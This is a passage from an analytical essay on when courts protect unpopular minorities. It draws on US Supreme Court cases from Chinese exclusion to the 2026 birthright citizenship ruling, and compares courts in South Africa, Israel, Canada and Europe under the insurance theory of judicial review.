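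In Wong Wing v. United States (1896), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not sentence people to hard labour without a jury trial. The ruling followed from Gray's reasoning, because hard labour was clearly a punishment even if deportation was not. A federal commissioner had sentenced Wong Wing and three other men to 60 days in the Detroit House of Correction. The government could still deport them.

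Wong Kim Ark was born in San Francisco in 1873 to Chinese parents. They had settled in the country but could not naturalise (Forum Together, 2026). When he returned from a trip to China, officials refused to let him in, claiming that he was not a citizen. In United States v. Wong Kim Ark (1898), the Court held by six votes to two that the Fourteenth Amendment had made him a citizen at birth. Justice Gray, who had also written Fong Yue Ting, wrote the opinion.

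The amendment's wording helps explain why the same judge ruled so differently, since it grants citizenship to "all persons born" in the country and subject to its jurisdiction. Just Security's *Counting the Votes in the Supreme Court's Birthright Citizenship Decision* quotes Gray's warning that the government's theory would also take citizenship from thousands of people with "English, Scotch, Irish, German or other European parentage." The government could not deny Wong's citizenship without threatening that of many white voters. Ely had seen this kind of protection in McCulloch v. Maryland, where a rule that covered powerful people also protected a vulnerable party.

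The government regained some power in United States v. Ju Toy (1905), when the Court let immigration officials make the final decision on whether a person arriving from abroad was a citizen. Someone with the same right as Wong could now lose it because an official did not believe him. Ng Fung Ho v. White (1922) gave more protection to people already in the country. If they claimed to be citizens and had some evidence, a judge had to decide the question before the government could deport them. Two of the four petitioners won a court hearing, but Ng Fung Ho, who did not claim citizenship, lost.

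None of these rulings stopped Chinese exclusion. Congress made it permanent in 1904, and the Chinese population fell from about 107,000 in the 1890 census to about 62,000 in 1920. Congress repealed exclusion in 1943, when China was an ally in the war against Japan. Wong's victory still came to matter more over time, because the children of the immigrants who stayed could vote and the government could not deport them.

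### Jehovah's Witnesses and the flag

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse to salute flags because they regard the gesture as worship of an image. In 1935 a Pennsylvania school district expelled two Witness children, aged 12 and 10. The Court upheld the expulsions eight to one in Minersville School District v. Gobitis (1940). Justice Felix Frankfurter argued that judges should leave such matters to school authorities. Stone dissented, relying on his Carolene Products footnote.

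In the months after the Gobitis ruling, mobs attacked Jehovah's Witnesses across the country and burned their meeting hall in Kennebunk, Maine. Schools expelled about 2,000 Witness children over the next few years. When West Virginia's board of education made the flag salute compulsory in 1942, it copied much of the Gobitis opinion into its order.

The Court overruled Gobitis by six votes to three in West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette (1943). Justices Black, Douglas and Murphy had said a year earlier that they had been wrong. Roosevelt had also appointed Robert Jackson, who wrote the opinion, and Wiley Rutledge, who joined it. The rest of the national government had moved the same way. Justice Department lawyers had criticised Gobitis, and Congress had adopted a flag code in 1942 that let civilians show respect by standing at attention.

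Barnette is the clearest success among these cases. West Virginia's officials were still in power and still wanted the flag salute, yet the ruling let expelled children return to school during wartime. No later Court has reversed it. But the justices were not defying the coalition that had appointed them.

The Witnesses did much worse against the federal government. About 4,000 of them went to prison for draft offences during the war. In Falbo v. United States (1944), a Witness wanted to argue at his trial that his draft board had wrongly denied him a minister's exemption. The Court refused, with only Justice Murphy dissenting. In 1946, after the fighting had ended, it allowed some defendants to make that argument.

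### Guantánamo and a recent act of Congress

In January 2002 the government began holding foreign terrorism suspects at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. The detainees asked for habeas corpus, a procedure that makes the government justify a prisoner's detention to a judge. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the federal habeas statute covered them. Congress amended the statute, and the Court read the amendment narrowly. In October 2006 Congress passed the Military Commissions Act, with a Senate vote of 65 to 34, and the Act clearly took the detainees' cases away from the courts.

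In April 2007 the justices declined to hear a challenge to the act. They changed their minds that June, which they very rarely do, and a year later struck down the provision five to four in Boumediene v. Bush (2008). The Constitution forbids the government to suspend habeas corpus except when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion. Justice Anthony Kennedy held that this guarantee applied at Guantánamo and that the review Congress had offered instead was inadequate.

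Boumediene comes closer than any other win here to the situation in which Dahl expected judges to fail. The law was 20 months old, the president who had signed it was still in office, and it harmed foreigners whom the government called terrorists. But the coalition behind the law had weakened. Republicans had lost both chambers of Congress a month after passing it. In September 2007, 56 senators supported restoring habeas corpus, four short of the number needed to end debate. Both main presidential candidates in 2008 wanted to close the prison, although the Republican, John McCain, condemned the ruling.

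The detainees themselves were no more popular. In May 2009 a Senate with a large Democratic majority voted 90 to 6 to block money for closing Guantánamo.

A judge found too little evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene, and he went free more than seven years after his arrest in Bosnia. Other detainees won most of the early hearings. But from 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington made it easier for the government to prove its case, and detainees lost almost every time. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals. The detainees had won a right to a hearing, but other judges later weakened it without overruling the decision that granted it.

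### The birthright citizenship order

On January 20, 2025, hours after his second inauguration, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of children born in the United States to mothers who were in the country unlawfully, or lawfully but temporarily, for example as students or tourists. The order did not apply if the father was a citizen or lawful permanent resident.

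Several judges blocked the order for the whole country. The government asked the Supreme Court to decide only whether a single district judge could do that, not whether the order was lawful. In Trump v. CASA (June 2025), the Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed judges' powers. News From The States reported that the order could then take effect by July 27 in the 28 states that had not initially sued.

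The Court had left open the possibility of class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. On July 10 Judge Joseph Laplante of New Hampshire, an appointee of George W. Bush, provisionally recognised a class of all the affected children and blocked the order for them. He said the decision was "not a close call" (Axios, *Trump's birthright citizenship order blocked by judge despite SCOTUS ruling*, 2025). The order never came into force because lower courts kept blocking it (JURIST, *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling*).

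A class action suited these children because one legal question decided all of their cases. It is harder to form a class of people whom police have stopped or detained for different reasons, so CASA may harm other minorities more than it harmed these children.

Later in 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the order itself was lawful, before the regional federal appeals court had ruled in Laplante's case. In *Trump v. Barbara*, decided on June 30, 2026, Chief Justice Roberts held that both groups of children are citizens at birth. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson joined him.

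Roberts began with English common law. The king owed protection to any child born in territory he controlled, and the child owed him allegiance in return, no matter how briefly the parents stayed. The rule even covered the children of Roma people, whom English law ordered to leave on pain of imprisonment or death. American courts kept this rule after independence, but Dred Scott departed from it by making citizenship depend on descent. The Fourteenth Amendment restored the old rule and made it part of the Constitution so that Congress could not repeal it.

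The dispute was over the amendment's requirement that a child be "subject to the jurisdiction" of the United States. Roberts read this to mean subject to the country's power to govern. Foreign diplomats are largely exempt from that power, and the government had ceded part of it to Native American tribes in the 19th century, which is why the children of diplomats and tribal members were traditionally excepted. Tourists and unauthorised immigrants have no such exemption. Roberts also relied on Wong Kim Ark, which the government had not asked the Court to overrule.

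The government argued that the amendment covered only children whose parents had their permanent home, or domicile, in the United States. Roberts found "scant evidence" that anyone had understood it that way when the states ratified it. He noted that the words the order relied on, including "mother", "father" and "lawful", do not appear in the clause. In a footnote, he recalled that in 1898 the government had claimed that Chinese people, as a rule, were only temporary residents. Officials could similarly use a domicile test against a disliked minority by deciding that its members had no permanent home in the country.

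### Five votes or seven

Justice Kavanaugh cast a sixth vote against the order, but only because it violated a federal statute. Congress had used the amendment's words in its 1940 citizenship law. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains, Kavanaugh reasoned that Congress knew how the Court had read those words in *Wong Kim Ark* and would have chosen different ones if it had wanted more exceptions. He thought Congress could still add them.

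| Justices | Whom the Citizenship Clause covers | Could Congress pass the order as a law? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett, Jackson | Nearly everyone born in the country, including both groups | No |
| Kavanaugh | Exceptions possible for both groups | Yes |
| Thomas, Gorsuch | Children whose parents have their permanent home in the country | Yes for visitors' children; doubtful for settled families |
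| Alito | Children who owe allegiance only to the United States | Yes |

Commentators disagree about how narrow the constitutional victory was. *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s site, concludes that the principle survived by a single vote. Just Security counts at least a 7–2 majority, and perhaps 8–1, against denying citizenship to children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully. Many of these mothers have lived in the United States for years, so their children would be citizens even under Thomas's domicile test. Gorsuch wrote that he had doubts about applying the order to such families.

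Each count is reasonable for a different group of children. Only five justices clearly protected a tourist's child. A child whose parents have lived in Texas for ten years without permission might win seven votes, though Thomas and Gorsuch did not commit to that result in a future case. An 8–1 count is hard to defend. It includes Kavanaugh because he accepted Wong Kim Ark as precedent, but *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes him as writing that Congress could create exceptions for children of parents "unlawfully or temporarily in the country".

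### What Congress and the president did next

Trump's coalition controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress when the Court ruled, but it had not passed its birthright citizenship policy as a law. By December 2025, a bill to limit birthright citizenship had 71 cosponsors in the 435-member House, and a similar Senate bill had seven, according to NumbersUSA's *Supreme Court to rule on Birthright Citizenship* (2025). Republicans could still pass immigration measures, but only narrowly. Their $70 billion immigration enforcement package cleared the House by 214 votes to 212 in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *GOP immigration funding bill clears House, heads to Trump* (2026).

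After losing, Trump said he could "easily make it up in Congress through Legislation", according to ABC News' *Trump says 'too bad' SCOTUS upheld birthright citizenship* (2026). Representative John McGuire introduced a bill on July 9 to write both of the order's exclusions into law, and other members introduced at least two more the following week. Trump promised to ask the justices to rehear the case at once, but the deadline passed in July with no sign that his administration had done so, according to WOGX's *Window closes for Trump administration to ask Supreme Court to reconsider* (2026).

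On August 6 he issued a second, narrower order. It listed four kinds of children whose citizenship agencies should not recognise if neither parent was a citizen:

- children of "alien enemies", which it defined to include members of designated foreign terrorist organisations
- children of foreign government employees, not only of diplomats
- children whose parents had paid to arrange a birth in the country or had used fraud to obtain citizenship
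- children born in US territories where no federal statute grants citizenship

The first category stretches an old wartime rule to cover criminal gangs, as Trump's proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act did. The common-law exception for enemies applied to births in places that a hostile army had occupied.

On September 2, in *CASA, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Judge Deborah Boardman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland blocked the new order for the same class of children. She did not need to rule on each new exception because the Supreme Court had already held that these children were citizens. Two days later, the Department of Homeland Security put one of the four categories into a regulation that acknowledged her injunction, according to IMI Daily's *Court Blocks Trump's New Birthright Order, DHS Writes It Into Regulation Anyway*. Another district court blocked the order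 on November 25, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Blocks New President Trump Birthright Citizenship Executive Order* (2026).

Congress can still end birthright citizenship in some U.S. territories by an ordinary vote, because people born there receive citizenship under federal statutes. SCOTUSblog's *Challenge brought to Trump's new birthright citizenship order* (2026) describes a bill to end it in Puerto Rico, Guam and two other territories from January 2027.

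The protection has held so far for the children in the class. A constitutional amendment to reverse Barbara would need the support of two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It would be easier to pass a statute and replace one of the five justices in the majority. The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes both steps unlikely before 2029, but a lasting political majority could wait until then.

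### Losses before the same Court

The same nine justices also heard claims from other minorities in 2025 and 2026, and ruled against several of them.

In United States v. Skrmetti (2025), the Supreme Court upheld by six votes to three a Tennessee law that bans puberty blockers and hormones as treatment for minors who want to live as a different sex. Roberts held that the law classified patients by age and by the purpose of the treatment, rather than by sex or transgender status, so Tennessee needed only a rational basis for it. He left the policy to "the people, their elected representatives, and the democratic process". Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court was abandoning transgender children to "political whims". More than 20 states had passed similar laws. The Biden administration had brought the case against Tennessee, but the Trump administration dropped the federal government's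 objection to the law before the Court ruled.

In September 2025, in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo, the Supreme Court let immigration agents in Los Angeles resume stops that a district judge had restricted. She had found that agents were probably choosing whom to stop by their apparent ethnicity, language, location and type of work. The majority gave no reasons for its order.

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. After a federal court found that a congressional map with one majority-Black district out of six probably violated the Voting Rights Act, the legislature drew a map with two. Other voters sued, arguing that the new map unlawfully sorted people by race, and in Louisiana v. Callais (2026) the Supreme Court ruled against the Black voters who defended it. Those voters had won protection from Congress and then a second district from their legislature, so judicial review took away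 something they had gained through politics.

### What the wins share

The table puts the five questions from the start to the six wins.

| Ruling | Did a majority want the policy? | Was it still in power? | Did the Court block the policy? | Did the block last? | Did people's lives change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong Wing (1896) | Yes, but it was a minor part of exclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little |
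| Wong Kim Ark (1898) | Officials did; Congress had not voted on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over generations |
| Ng Fung Ho (1922) | Unclear | Yes | For people with evidence of citizenship | Yes | For some |
| Barnette (1943) | Yes, in the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, quickly |
| Boumediene (2008) | Yes | The president, but not Congress | In part | In part | For some |
| Barbara (2026) | The president did; Congress had not voted on it | Yes | Yes | So far | Yes |

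In none of the rows did the Court permanently stop a major policy that Congress had recently passed and still firmly supported. Comparing the wins with the losses helps show which features of the wins mattered.

Explicit constitutional text helped the claimants in Wong Wing, Wong Kim Ark, Boumediene and Barbara. Each could point to a specific guarantee, whereas the families in Skrmetti relied on the general promise of equal protection. But text is not enough, since the Court rejected a First Amendment claim in Gobitis and then accepted it in Barnette under the same wording. The Fifteenth Amendment specifically forbids racial discrimination in voting, yet the Black voters in Giles v. Harris lost. In Barbara, four justices rejected the claimants' reading even though the text was clear and a 128-year-old precedent supported it.

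Claims for a fair procedure also tend to succeed, since the majority can grant a hearing and often still get what it wants. Wong Wing, Ng Fung Ho and Boumediene won on such claims, as did the Venezuelans who demanded notice before deportation. But the men in Fong Yue Ting asked for a jury trial and lost, because giving one to every unregistered labourer might have made mass deportation impossible.

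A court takes less risk in ruling against officials who acted without a new statute, because it can say it is enforcing the law Congress passed. Kavanaugh's vote in Barbara is direct evidence, since he would have allowed Congress to do what he forbade the president to do. Endo won on similar grounds. But the travellers in Trump v. Hawaii and the workers in Vasquez Perdomo also challenged executive action, and both groups lost.

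The fourth feature, a weakening coalition, clearly fits Boumediene. It fits Barbara less well, because Republicans still held Congress that June, though with a tiny working majority. It does not fit the Chinese cases at all. Wong Kim Ark won while exclusion had strong support, and Congress made exclusion permanent six years later.

The victories of Chinese litigants left the majority's main policy in place, as did Barnette and Barbara. Exclusion continued after Wong Kim Ark, school flag ceremonies continued after Barnette, and the government can still deport the parents of the children in Barbara. Rulings for Chae Chan Ping or for the families in Skrmetti would have defeated the central purpose of the laws they challenged. Gobitis is again the exception, since excusing two children would have barely affected the school.

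Taken together, the cases suggest that a court is more likely to protect an unpopular minority when:

1. the constitution states the right in specific words, and earlier judges have applied them in similar cases;
2. the minority asks for a hearing or trial, not for an end to the policy;
3. the policy comes from executive officials or a local body, not from a recent act of the national legislature;
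4. the coalition behind the policy is divided or losing power;
5. a ruling for the minority would leave the majority's main aim intact;
6. the same rule protects people whom the majority cares about, as in Wong Kim Ark.

Each of the six wins arguably met at least three of these conditions, but so did Gobitis, which the Witnesses lost. Six famous wins are also a small sample compared with the 963 cases in which Whittington found that the Court had upheld a federal law. A fairer test would apply the conditions to randomly chosen cases, scored by someone who didn't know who had won.

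## Courts under lasting majorities in other countries

The two main American parties have usually taken turns in power, so the US Supreme Court has seldom faced a national majority that expected to keep winning. In some other countries, one party or community has held power for decades. Their histories help explain why a government would tolerate a court's independence when it has the power to end it.

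### Courts as political insurance

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, looks to the self-interest of the politicians who write constitutions. They do not know who will win the elections that follow. A party that might lose wants protection from the winners, and a court can provide it cheaply, since a few judges cost less than a second legislative chamber. On this insurance theory, politicians accept judicial review when:

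chance of losing power × cost of losing > cost of living with independent judges

Suppose that losing power would do a party 100 units of harm and that independent judges would do it 10. A party with an even chance of losing expects 50 units of harm from defeat, so it wants the court, but one that puts its chance of losing at 5 percent expects only 5 and does not want it. A lasting majority is in the second party's position. It might still want a court if defeat would be ruinous, or if it trusted the judges to stay loyal, but otherwise it has little reason to tolerate one.

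According to the theory, parties that alternate in office set up a court to protect themselves from each other, and a minority that never governs benefits only when the same rules happen to cover it.

A rival theory holds that courts exist to make promises credible. If so, a dominant party should instead accept a strong court, because smaller parties would otherwise refuse to join the bargain. Ginsburg compared the two theories across eighteen countries, with data from Eastern Europe, and found that powerful courts were associated with divided politics rather than with a dominant party. The sample was small, and the countries had much else in common.

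France is a clearer case because its rules changed. Charles de Gaulle, who was confident of winning elections, had the 1958 constitution drafted around his own leadership. Under it, the Constitutional Council could review a law only before the law took effect, and only if one of a few senior officeholders asked. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party depended on coalition partners, let groups of opposition legislators request review too. Ginsburg argues that Giscard's party wanted access to the Council for when it lost power. Opposition legislators have requested review often since then.

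Researchers later tested the theory on 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006. They counted how dangerous it was to lose office as well as how likely:

demand for insurance = strength of the opposition × (1 + share of past leaders punished)

The strength of the opposition runs from 0 to 1, and "punished" means jailed, exiled or killed after leaving office. If the opposition scores 0.4, demand is 0.4 in a country that has punished none of its former leaders and 0.8 in one that has punished them all. If the opposition scores zero, demand is zero regardless of how many former leaders were punished. Courts were more independent where demand was higher, even after the researchers allowed for national wealth and the age of the democracy.

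Nearly three-quarters of the constitutions now in force provide for judicial review, according to Ginsburg and Versteeg, and many of those belong to countries that are not democracies, although Ginsburg wrote in 2002 that autocrats have no need for it. In *Courts’ Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg cite research finding that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt created an independent constitutional court to attract foreign investors. *Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts*, which covers 172 countries from 1947 to 2019, attributes much of the spread of these courts to the Venice Commission, a European advisory body that promotes them.

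These findings mostly concern why countries set up courts. A government can create a court to please investors or foreign advisers and then ignore it. The insurance theory is more useful for explaining what happens when its judges rule against people who expect to stay in power.

### South Africa's Coloured vote cases

When the Union of South Africa was formed in 1910, the Cape was the only province where a substantial number of men who were not white could vote. Some were Black Africans, and others were people whom South African law called Coloured, mostly of mixed ancestry. Under the South Africa Act, which served as the constitution, Parliament could disqualify Cape voters by race only if two-thirds of all members of both houses agreed in a joint sitting. In 1936 the government secured that majority and moved Black African voters to a separate electoral roll.

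The National Party came to power in 1948 on a programme of apartheid, or racial separation. With a small ally, it had won more seats than its opponents but fewer votes. In 1951 it passed a law moving the Cape's Coloured voters, some 50,000 people, to a separate roll that would elect four white members of the lower house. Most Coloured voters supported the opposition, so the change would also make the government's majority safer. The party lacked a two-thirds majority in Parliament, so it passed the law by a simple majority in each house.

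Coloured voters sued. The government argued that Parliament had been free to choose its own procedures since Britain gave up legal control in 1931. The Appellate Division, the country's highest court, had accepted a similar argument in 1937, when a Black voter challenged his removal from the voters' roll. In March 1952, in Harris v. Minister of the Interior, the court unanimously rejected the argument. It held that on this subject, "Parliament" meant both houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority, so the 1951 law was void.

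The government responded with an act that let members of both houses sit as the "High Court of Parliament" and overturn any ruling against an act of Parliament. The opposition boycotted the new court, and the remaining members reversed the Harris decision that August. In November the Appellate Division struck down this act as well, again unanimously. It reasoned that the constitution's guarantee required a real court to enforce it, and that the High Court of Parliament was still just Parliament.

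The government obeyed, and Coloured voters stayed on the common roll for the 1953 election. The National Party won with more seats than before. It then tried to pass the law with the required two-thirds majority, but the votes at joint sittings in 1953 and 1954 fell short.

In 1955, under a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, the government enlarged both the court and the Senate. One act required eleven judges, instead of five, to hear any challenge to an act of Parliament, and the government chose the additional judges. Another increased the Senate from 48 members to 89 and gave all of a province's elected seats to the party that controlled it. The National Party ended up with 77 senators.

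| | Old Senate | New Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Members of both houses | 159 + 48 = 207 | 159 + 89 = 248 |
| Two-thirds majority | 138 | 166 |
| National Party seats in the lower house | 94 | 94 |
| Senators it needed | 44 of 48 | 72 of 89 |
| Senators it had | Too few | 77 |

In 1956 a joint sitting of Parliament validated the 1951 law and repealed the protection for Cape voters. It also barred courts from reviewing acts of Parliament, except those affecting the equal status of English and Afrikaans. The guarantee of equal status, which white voters of both language groups relied on, remained in place.

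The Appellate Division upheld the new arrangements by ten votes to one in Collins v. Minister of the Interior (1957). Chief Justice Albert Centlivres, who had ruled against the government in both 1952 cases, wrote for the majority. He reasoned that Parliament could change the Senate by ordinary law and that its motive was irrelevant. The dissenter, Oliver Schreiner, thought that a Senate designed to get around the two-thirds rule was not the kind of house the rule required. The government later passed him over twice for chief justice.

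Centlivres's vote suggests that the government may not have needed its extra judges. The new Senate let the government satisfy the exact words of the constitution, and judges who had relied on those words in 1952 found it hard to object. The wording was precise enough to support the first rulings, so the government could also see from it what it had to change.

The judges had other advantages that minorities rarely enjoy. They were unanimous in 1952, and a large movement of white war veterans, the Torch Commando, held mass protests to defend the constitution. Even so, they only delayed the law by about five years and saved the Coloured vote for one general election. Unlike many of Franklin Roosevelt's Democrats in 1937, the National Party's members supported their leader's plan to enlarge the court. In 1968 Parliament also abolished the four separate seats.

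White South Africans were a majority of the electorate but only about 21 percent of the population in the 1951 census. Black Africans were more than two-thirds of the population and had three representatives in the lower house, all of them white. The cases therefore show what a group that controls the vote can do to a court, even when that group is a minority of the population.

### The same party facing defeat

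The National Party governed until 1994. In its last years, as it negotiated the end of white rule, it came to favour a bill of rights and a constitutional court to enforce it. Black South Africans were about to get the vote, and the party knew it would lose its majority. It could still bargain for these protections because it controlled the army and the state, and the interim constitution of 1993 included both the bill of rights and the court. The party had crippled judicial review when it felt secure, but now wanted it as protection, as the insurance theory predicts.

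The theory less easily explains why the African National Congress (ANC), which had led the struggle against apartheid, accepted a strong court and mostly obeyed it. The ANC expected to win the first election open to everyone, took about 63 percent of the vote, and kept its majority for thirty years. Chilton and Versteeg cite the legal scholar Heinz Klug, who attributes the court's early success partly to its striking down both apartheid laws and ANC laws, so that neither side always lost. President Jacob Zuma later called some of the judges "counter revolutionaries". In 2021, after he had left office, the court sent him to prison for contempt.

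The Constitutional Court also protected an unpopular minority during this period. In 2005 it held that same-sex couples had a right to marry and gave Parliament a year to change the law, although most South Africans disapproved of homosexuality. The constitution expressly forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation, and ANC leaders told their members to vote for the bill. The judges went against public opinion but had the support of the governing party's leaders, much as American judges had the support of the executive branch in Brown. A lasting majority therefore does not always attack its court, but this ruling gives little reason to think the judges could have stopped the ANC from doing something it was determined to do.

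### Israel's Arab citizens

In Israel the lasting majority is the Jewish community rather than any one party. Jewish parties compete and take turns in government, so on the insurance theory each has reason to want independent judges. Arab citizens are about a fifth of the population, but Arab parties have almost never belonged to a governing coalition. Arab citizens can still bring claims to a court that rival Jewish parties have had their own reasons to preserve.

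Israel has a series of Basic Laws rather than a single written constitution. The Knesset, its parliament, can pass or change most of them by an ordinary majority. The Supreme Court hears petitions against the state as the High Court of Justice, and since the 1990s it has claimed the power to strike down ordinary statutes.

Arab citizens have won some narrower disputes in Israel. Adel and Iman Ka'adan, an Arab couple, wanted to build a house in Katzir, a community that the Jewish Agency had established on state land for Jewish residents. In Ka'adan v. Israel Land Administration (2000), the High Court held that the state could not discriminate between Jewish and Arab citizens in allocating land, either directly or by transferring the land to another body that would discriminate. The court ordered officials to reconsider the couple's application but did not grant them a plot, which they received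 only years later.

In Ka'adan, the judges ruled against officials, not a statute. In 2011 the Knesset passed a law letting admissions committees in small communities in northern and southern Israel reject applicants who did not suit the community's "social-cultural fabric". The law prohibited rejection on grounds such as religion or nationality, but critics expected committees to use the vaguer test to keep Arab families out. The High Court dismissed a challenge in 2014 by five to four, holding that it was too early to judge how the law would work. The Knesset extended the law to larger communities in 2023.

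The High Court also upheld a law under which most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza could not live in Israel with spouses who were Israeli citizens. The government defended the law on security grounds, and most of the citizens it affected were Arab. The vote was six to five in both 2006 and 2012.

In 2018, the Knesset passed the Nation-State Law by 62 votes to 55. This Basic Law reserves the right of national self-determination in Israel to the Jewish people, ends Arabic's status as an official language, and calls Jewish settlement a national value. It does not mention equality. In July 2021, the High Court upheld the law by ten votes to one. Chief Justice Esther Hayut read it as compatible with the equal rights of individual citizens, which she found elsewhere in Israeli law. George Karra, the only Arab judge on the panel, dissented.

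Hayut's reading gives later judges a reason to rule against officials who cite the law to justify discrimination, but it left the law's full text in force. The majority also suggested that judges could void a Basic Law only in an extreme case, such as if it denied Israel's character as a Jewish or a democratic state.

In January 2024, Israel's Supreme Court voted eight to seven to strike down an amendment to a Basic Law that had stopped judges from reviewing whether government decisions were reasonable. The amendment was part of a plan to weaken the courts, and hundreds of thousands of Israelis, most of them Jewish, had protested against the plan for months. Arab opponents of the Nation-State Law had much less support from the Jewish majority, though the two laws also raised different legal questions.

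### Quebec's religious symbols law

In Canada, a majority can override some rights without interfering with the judges. Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the "notwithstanding clause", lets an ordinary majority in Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain rights, including religious freedom and equality. The declaration expires after five years, but legislators can renew it indefinitely. They cannot use the clause against some other rights, such as the right to vote.

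Quebec's Bill 21, passed in 2019, forbids many public employees, including teachers and police officers, to wear religious symbols at work. In *Bill 21 in the Supreme Court of Canada* (2026), the English Montreal School Board reports that the teachers it could not hire were overwhelmingly Muslim women who wear the hijab. The legislature invoked the notwithstanding clause in the law itself, before any court had considered it. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, takes this as an implicit admission that the law violated the Charter.

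The school board won in Quebec's Superior Court in 2021 by relying on minority-language education rights, which the clause cannot override. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2024. On November 27, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld almost all of the law in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Six of the seven judges who heard the case agreed that Quebec had used the clause validly. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner, who wrote that the clause leaves legislatures to judge the merits of using it. Quebec did not have to show a good reason for using the clause or wait until it had lost in court.

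The challengers' closest loss, by four votes to three, was on section 28 of the Charter, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". All seven judges struck down one rule, on covered faces, as it applied to elected members of the legislature, because it infringed democratic rights that the notwithstanding clause (section 33) cannot override.

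The judges left it unclear whether a court can declare that a law shielded by the notwithstanding clause violates rights, even though the law stays in force. According to CBA National, four judges thought a court can, though only three would have made such a declaration about Bill 21. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this amounts to a binding decision, because the fourth judge would have struck the law down and did not need to decide the point. Nine judges will consider the question in March 2027, in an appeal from Saskatchewan. Mach (2026) reports in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that lawyers already expect more challenges to laws that use the clause.

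A court declaration that Bill 21 violates rights would not let a Quebec teacher wear a hijab in class. It might embarrass legislators when the notwithstanding clause comes up for renewal after five years, which would help most where the majority is small or uneasy. Quebec has already renewed the clause once for Bill 21.

Some scholars defend this arrangement as a way to protect courts. Stephen Gardbaum, cited by Chilton and Versteeg, argues that judges keep their independence longer if legislators have the last word. The contrast with South Africa partly supports him. The National Party enlarged a court and rebuilt a Senate to get its law, whereas Quebec's government needed only a legislative vote. But the Canadian judges avoided a conflict with the government partly because they lacked the power to prevail.

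Quebec's majority is regional, and American judges have had their greatest success against regional majorities. Canada's notwithstanding clause denies Canadian judges much of that advantage. If the US Constitution had had a similar clause in 1954, Southern legislatures could have shielded segregated schools from Brown by a simple vote every five years.

### Comparing many countries

These countries are not a representative sample, and scholars tend to write about the courts that make news. Chilton and Versteeg therefore looked for a general pattern. They recorded which constitutions contained each of nine rights, including freedom of religion and expression and freedom from torture. They measured how far governments respected most of these rights using scores based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. For the rights to education and health, they used public spending.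 They counted a country as having a constitutional court if its judges were independent and had the power of judicial review.

Countries that adopt a right may differ from those that do not, so Chilton and Versteeg first estimated how likely each country was to have it, given the rest of its constitution. They then matched countries that had the right with similar ones that lacked it, and estimated:

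respect for the right = a × right + b × court + c × (right and court together) + other factors

The number they wanted was c. If independent judges make written rights more effective, c should be positive.

| Right | Is practice better where the constitution contains it? | Does the right do more where there is an independent court? |
|---|---|---|
| Forming unions, forming parties, religion | Yes | No clear difference |
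| Freedom from torture | Slightly worse, on weak evidence | No clear difference |
| Freedom of movement | No clear difference | Less |
| Gender equality, expression, education, health care | No clear difference | No clear difference |

None of the nine rights worked reliably better with an independent court. The result for freedom of movement looks like a quirk of the data, since the estimates for b and c are both very large and nearly cancel out. Very few countries have an independent court but lack the right, which makes the comparison fragile.

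The lack of a clear difference does not rule out an effect. For religion, the estimate of c was 0.96, almost as large as the effect of the right itself, but with a margin of error of about 1.2 either way. Chilton and Versteeg also found that countries with independent judges respect rights more in general, but they found no sign that judges close the gap between a constitution's promises and a government's conduct. Their scores describe whole countries, so a government could score well on religious freedom while persecuting one small sect.

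A 2012 study of the 27 countries then in the European Union and four prospective members measured judicial independence separately from judicial review, the power to strike down laws. Expert ratings of judicial independence had the strongest positive association with human rights of any factor measured, while judicial review had no statistically significant effect.

The study observed 31 countries at a single point in time, so it could have detected only a large effect. All but a few of them were also stable democracies, and the European Court of Human Rights could hear complaints against them whatever powers their own judges had. Still, the result fits familiar cases such as the Netherlands, which forbids its courts to test acts of parliament against the constitution and has one of the better records on rights.

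Under the insurance theory, political competition is one possible reason why independent judges and respect for rights go together. Parties that expect to lose some elections have reason to leave judges alone and to avoid abuses that their successors might copy. Judges may therefore contribute less to protecting rights than the correlation implies. A minority under a lasting majority would lack this competition and would not keep independent judges for long.

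Chilton and Versteeg's first explanation is that politicians retaliate against courts. Hungary's constitutional court struck down about a third of the laws it reviewed between 1990 and 1995. After the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it ended the opposition's veto over judicial nominees, enlarged the court and removed many fiscal matters from the court's jurisdiction. It also abolished a procedure that had let any citizen challenge a law. Poland's government refused to swear in judges whom its predecessor had chosen, then declined to publish rulings it disliked. In India, Parliament kept amending the constitution to reverse decisions that favoured landowners until the judges gave way.

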